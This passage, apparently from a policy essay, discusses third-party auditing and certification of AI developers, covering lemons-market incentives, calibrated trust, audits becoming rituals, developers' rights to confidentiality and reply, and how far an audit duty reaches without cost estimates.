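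Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification using George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a careful AI tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 90 to make, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 50. If half the tools on sale are of each kind, buyers will pay at most 80, the average value, so careful companies lose 10 on each sale and leave the market. If a certificate cost 5 per tool and only careful tools could get one, careful companies could charge 100 and earn 5.

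This works only if the certificate is accurate. If assessors also certified half of the careless tools, a certified tool would be worth only about 87 on average. A careful tool would cost 95 to make and certify, so careful companies would lose money again. In this example, they can stay in business only if assessors certify fewer than about one in seven careless tools.

Evidence that certification would benefit companies financially is limited. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey collected a small group's opinions and did not measure returns. The SOC 2 security standard is a more encouraging example, because many business customers began to demand it even though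 no law required it. This shows that a certificate can influence purchases, but not that SOC 2 made customers' data safer.

More trust isn't always better either. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to place their trust well, which sometimes means refusing it. Suppose a medical AI tool gets 2% of its answers wrong, and doctors check half of the answers and catch every error in that half. Then 1% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. Certification leads the developer to cut the error rate to 1.5%, but doctors now trust the tool more and check only a fifth of its answers. Unnoticed errors rise to 1.2% of all answers, even though the tool has improved.

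A certificate should state what the assessors tested, what they couldn't test and when it expires. Researchers could then see whether buyers trust accurate tools more than inaccurate ones. If a certificate raised trust in both equally, it would help sales but wouldn't justify the added trust.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

An audit can meet all the formal requirements without revealing anything. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that this is a common weakness of auditing. Auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of the work those controls are supposed to protect. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit, and the audit reassures people more than it informs them. When an audit fails, people tend to blame the auditor and demand more audits.

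An AI audit could easily have the same problem. An assessor might confirm that a developer has a safety committee, a monitoring policy and complete records, without testing whether the monitoring catches a dangerous agent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

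Making audits compulsory may not stop companies from doing them only for show. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent such tests, but Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system just to comply with the law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are similarly concerned that a minimum standard can become the most that companies attempt.

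Power's criticism applies well to the old pollution audits in Gujarat, but the trial there also showed that better incentives can make ritual audits informative. The criticism is therefore a strong reason to test auditors, but not to give up on audits.

An audit that finds nothing isn't necessarily a ritual, and planted flaws can help distinguish a good developer from a poor assessor.

### What developers can ask in return

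Developers also have legitimate claims, including confidentiality. According to The Indian Express, companies and assessors have discussed letting a developer's staff watch embedded assessors at work, and barring assessors at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observation could prevent leaks, but employees would speak less freely with a colleague in the room. The ban would undermine a shared system because assessors could no longer compare developers directly, and each assessor would depend more on a single company.

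The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include less restrictive protections, such as conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a secure working environment at OpenAI. A cooling-off period could also keep a scarce specialist idle, so it should last only as long as the secrets remain valuable.

Developers should also have a fair chance to respond, because assessors make mistakes. A developer should be able to see the findings before publication, correct errors and have its reply published. As an investor and business adviser writes in a Financial Express opinion piece, "Correcting facts is not editorial control." The writer suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide which dangerous details to withhold. The public version would still record the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any important disagreement.

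One reason is the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. A developer shouldn't have the final say on whether its own claims are true or which evidence is too sensitive to publish, nor should an assessor have the final say on a complaint about its own work.

Finally, the burden should be proportionate to the risk. The same opinion piece contrasts a system that recommends a restaurant with one that influences medical decisions. Proportionality would also rule out the unfair charges on small developers described earlier. These claims affect how assessors carry out checks and how much they may ask for, but they don't entitle a developer of dangerous models to refuse all checks.

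### How far a duty goes without numbers

The four arguments can show that somebody should check powerful developers, and they offer a lot of guidance on who should do it and what the public should learn. But they can't show how much to spend. The hypothetical $250,000 and $20 million audits both provide evidence of care, so a duty to provide evidence isn't enough to choose between them. People exposed to polluted water or unsafe buildings have similar claims, and a government can't spend unlimited money on all of them.

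A government can still avoid estimating the harm prevented if it sets a standard, then looks for the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose it requires assessors to find 80% of planted flaws and wrongly fail no more than 10% of clean systems. If one method achieves this for $3 million and another for $5 million, the government should choose the cheaper one. But if a 95% detection rate would cost $20 million, the government cannot use any of the four arguments to determine whether the improvement is worth another $17 million.

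Reasons that don't depend on avoided harm can sometimes justify a check that costs more than the harm it prevents. If a $5 million audit prevents $3 million of harm on average, a government that requires it anyway is treating accountability as worth at least $2 million. Sunstein's reasoning about implicit judgements applies here, because others can ask whether $2 million is too much for accountability.

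Even without a price, the arguments hold only if audits are at least somewhat effective. As in the earlier game between two rival developers, a clean report is evidence only if assessors clear developers more often when the developers' claims are true than when they are false.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a developer's safety claim. If assessors clear 95% of developers whether their claims are true or false, a clean report should leave the reader 80% confident. If assessors clear 95% of developers with true claims but only 19% of those with false claims, a clean report should raise the reader's confidence to about 95%.

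If an audit clears both groups at the same rate, it gives exposed people no evidence of care, can't be used to check a public claim, and gives a board or regulator no basis for holding a developer to account. A legislature that ordered such an audit presumably wanted to learn something from it. The audit could be worse than none, because people unaware of this flaw might take a clean report as evidence that they were safe.
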